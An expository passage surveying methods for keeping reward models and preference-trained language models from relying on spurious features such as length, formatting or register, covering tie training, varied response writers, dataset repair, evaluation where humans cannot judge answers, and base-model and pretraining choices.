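Ties attack the competing feature directly. A *tie* is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in some feature that shouldn't matter. The developer labels each response as the winner half the time. If m is the score difference between them, the average loss is

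−½ [log sigmoid(m) + log sigmoid(−m)]

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 if one response leads by 2 points. Training on ties therefore pushes the weight on the competing feature towards zero, so the score difference in ordinary pairs has to come from something else.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) chose the ties with the largest differences in the model's scores, because a tie has no effect if the model already gives equal scores. They prove that, for a simplified linear model and under assumptions about how the ties vary, no other rule based only on those differences would reduce reliance on the competing feature more on average.

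They tested this on Llama 3.2 1B with DPO. In one task, the model recommended one of two hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age predicted the better hotel in training but the worse one in the test. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ties. In the other task, the safe response usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test, and accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ties. On artificial data, 500 selected ties also improved a small neural reward model by about 7.5 points.

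These tasks suit the method unusually well because the researchers could change the irrelevant details without affecting anything else. In ordinary preference data, a plainer version of an answer may also be less clear, and labeling the two versions a tie would teach the evaluator to ignore a real difference. Moya and colleagues don't address how to build reliable ties or how many to use.

### Varying the models that write the responses

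The way developers generate responses can create competing features in the first place. The *delta-learning hypothesis* proposes a cheap way to make preference pairs, in which a large model writes the preferred response, a smaller one writes the rejected response, and nobody compares the two. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show why using only two models is risky. If the models write independently and a feature appears in a share p of the larger model's responses and a share q of the smaller model's, a rule based on that feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

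½ + ½ |p − q|

If the larger model uses headings 80% of the time and the smaller one 30% of the time, headings alone predict 75% of the labels. More data from the same two models would not change that figure. Averaging over a dataset can also hide the problem. If the larger model uses more headings in maths answers and fewer in coding answers, the two differences may cancel in the average, but the trained model can still exploit each one by recognising the kind of question.

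Real pairs of models can differ this much. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B. Two OLMo 2 models wrote responses of similar length, but the responses could still be told apart by style. For maths answers from one pair of models, a classifier that used only formatting features perfectly separated the preferred responses from the rejected ones.

To measure the effect of using responses from only two models, Curci and colleagues trained text generators with DPO. A dataset that used many models and a language-model judge improved OLMo2-1B by an average of 4.8 points on four benchmarks. Versions with the same prompts but responses from only two models lowered its scores by an average of 0.1 points. The judge could account for much of that difference, so the researchers also tried responses from nine models without a judge, using benchmark scores to decide which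 model's response to prefer. For three of the four models they trained, the average gain was larger than with responses from two models (for example, 2.0 points instead of 0.8 for Gemma 2 2B). The gains were still well below those from judged data.

Curci and colleagues' formula describes the data, so it applies to any model trained on that data, including reward models, which they did not train. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models can infer which model wrote a response, which makes the problem more likely to carry over to them. The problem also applies to datasets like Clymer and colleagues', where ChatGPT often wrote only the worse responses.

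### Repairing a dataset in which correct answers are always formal

Suppose a company has 1,000 preference pairs in which the correct answer is always formal and the incorrect one always casual. For a question about the largest planet, the preferred answer is "The largest planet in the solar system is Jupiter" and the rejected one is "saturn i think". The company wants its reward model to score correctness regardless of formality.

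It should first check whether the existing reward model relies on register, by rewriting some correct answers casually and seeing how far their scores fall. If they fall a long way, the company can make the missing combinations by rewriting answers it already has. "its jupiter" is still correct, and "The largest planet in the solar system is Saturn" is still wrong, so the original labels carry over. Here is one possible mixture:

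| Preferred | Rejected | Pairs | Accuracy of a rule that scores only formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, formal | Incorrect, casual | 1,000 | 100% |
| Correct, casual | Incorrect, formal | 200 | 0% |
| Correct, formal | Incorrect, formal | 200 | 50% |
| Correct, casual | Incorrect, casual | 200 | 50% |

Before the repair, scoring formality was as accurate as scoring correctness, but on the new mixture it is right only 75% of the time. The pairs with matching register also rule out some stranger scoring rules. For example, a reward model could give 3 points to a correct casual answer, 2 to an incorrect formal one, 1 to a correct formal one and 0 to an incorrect casual one. It would get every pair in the first two rows right and still prefer an incorrect formal answer to a correct one.

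The rewriting can introduce new competing features. If one language model writes all the casual correct answers and another writes all the formal incorrect ones, the reward model may learn to tell the two models apart. A stock phrase that appears in 40% of one model's answers and 5% of the other's would predict about 68% of the labels in those pairs. To avoid this, the company should use several models and have each write both correct and incorrect answers. Formal answers also tend to be longer, so the company should ask for some short formal answers and some long casual ones.

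Someone needs to check that the rewriting hasn't changed the facts. In an audit of 100 of Ravuru and Srivastava's edited examples, 94 kept their original label. At that rate, 12 of the 200 pairs in the second row might contain an error.

The company could also add ties between formal and casual versions of the same answer, choosing the pairs whose two scores from the current reward model differ most.

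Finally, the company should separately measure accuracy on new pairs of casual correct answers and formal incorrect ones, with subjects and writers that are not in the training data. The 200 in the table is a starting point, and the company can keep adding training pairs until this accuracy stops rising. If the reward model gets the training pairs right but still fails on the new ones, it has probably memorised the exceptions, as with the length preference. Counterexamples on a wider range of questions would then help more than further rewrites of the same ones.

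### When people cannot judge the answers

This repair works because the company knows that Jupiter is the largest planet. For a proposed proof or a research plan, people may not know which response is better, in which case they can't label the disambiguating examples. These are also the cases where a reliable evaluator would be most useful.

Asking people to label such examples anyway could make matters worse. Suppose the intended feature is truth and the competing feature is what sounds right to a careful reader. The disambiguating examples are those where the truth sounds wrong, and a careful reader will choose the wrong response on them. A model that scores what sounds right would then fit the labels better than one that scores truth, and adding more of these labels would favor it further.

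To make a tie, a developer only has to know that two versions of an answer have the same content, which is easier than knowing whether the content is true. Ties and rewriting could therefore remove a preference for length, formatting or register even when nobody can check the answers. They can't separate truth from plausibility, because making a claim sound less plausible usually means changing the claim.

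The other option is to train only on questions that people can judge. Choosing them carefully should help. For instance, questions with a popular but wrong answer separate truth from common belief. But an evaluator could learn that difference for familiar myths and still score a research plan on plausibility rather than truth. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a language model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgement, so success on their tests might not carry over to tasks that people can't judge.

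Canavan and colleagues tested methods that train on easy tasks or use no labels, and found that none was reliable. They argue that earlier tests were too favourable because the datasets had no features more salient than truth, had equal numbers of true and false examples, and included only questions with an answer. But a developer looking for malicious code may have a collection that is 99% harmless, or entirely harmless, and won't know which. Some questions also have no factual answer, and an evaluator should give those a middling score. Canavan and colleagues built datasets with each of these problems, and the existing methods did significantly worse.

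Training is more likely to pick out the intended feature when the base model can already use it easily. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a task in which the model had to identify which of two blog posts was written by a man, something pretrained models do far better than people. Prompting the model with people's unreliable labels did not bring out its full ability. A developer may do better without such labels, but then needs some other reason to believe that the model is using the right feature.

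### Changing the base model

If the labels can't determine which feature the model learns, the base model's tendencies matter more. Before fine-tuning, a developer could compare several base models and pick one in which the intended feature is easier to extract than the features likely to compete with it. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, classifiers were more likely to use the intended feature when it was easier to extract than its competitors. The comparison still requires labelled examples of each feature, but easy examples may be enough.

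No base model is likely to be best for every feature. Trained on the same labelled data, RoBERTa ignored three patterns linked to contradiction that BERT relied on, and it did much better on HANS. On toxic comments, though, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was about three points lower than BERT's. The feature-strength researchers also found that a larger model helps more with harmfulness than with lying. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 preference pairs to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma on values such as agency and communion, so developers with a small preference dataset have more reason to choose the base model carefully for these values.

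Changing the pretraining data is more ambitious. Minder, Jiao and colleagues added short moral commentaries, written in the voice of an AI assistant, to 10% of the documents in a pretraining corpus. Half of these documents were harmful and half benign. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and then trained it to be an assistant. Across five tests designed to provoke harmful answers, attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time on average, 63% less often than with a model pretrained on the same documents without the commentaries. Removing harmful documents from the corpus gave no improvement.

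Each commentary followed a special token that marks the start of an assistant's turn. When the researchers used a different token in the later training, the model was no safer than the one trained without commentaries. A preference learned in pretraining may therefore have no effect unless fine-tuning uses the same cues. These were early results, and the researchers have since published a full paper with larger models.

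Minder and colleagues tested only models that generate text, so it is unclear how such a corpus would affect an evaluator. The commentaries teach a model what an assistant would say about a harmful text. That judgement might be easy for a reward head to extract, or the head might instead respond to the style of the commentaries and reward any response that moralises.

Most of the cheaper methods also lack a direct test. Clymer et al. and Liu et al. did train language-model evaluators with a reward head. But the main evidence for naming the feature, searching for patterns and uncertainty sampling comes from classifiers, and the language-model results for ties and varied writers come from text generators. None of these experiments varied both the pretraining corpus and the number of disambiguating pairs, so it is still unknown how many labels a better corpus would save.
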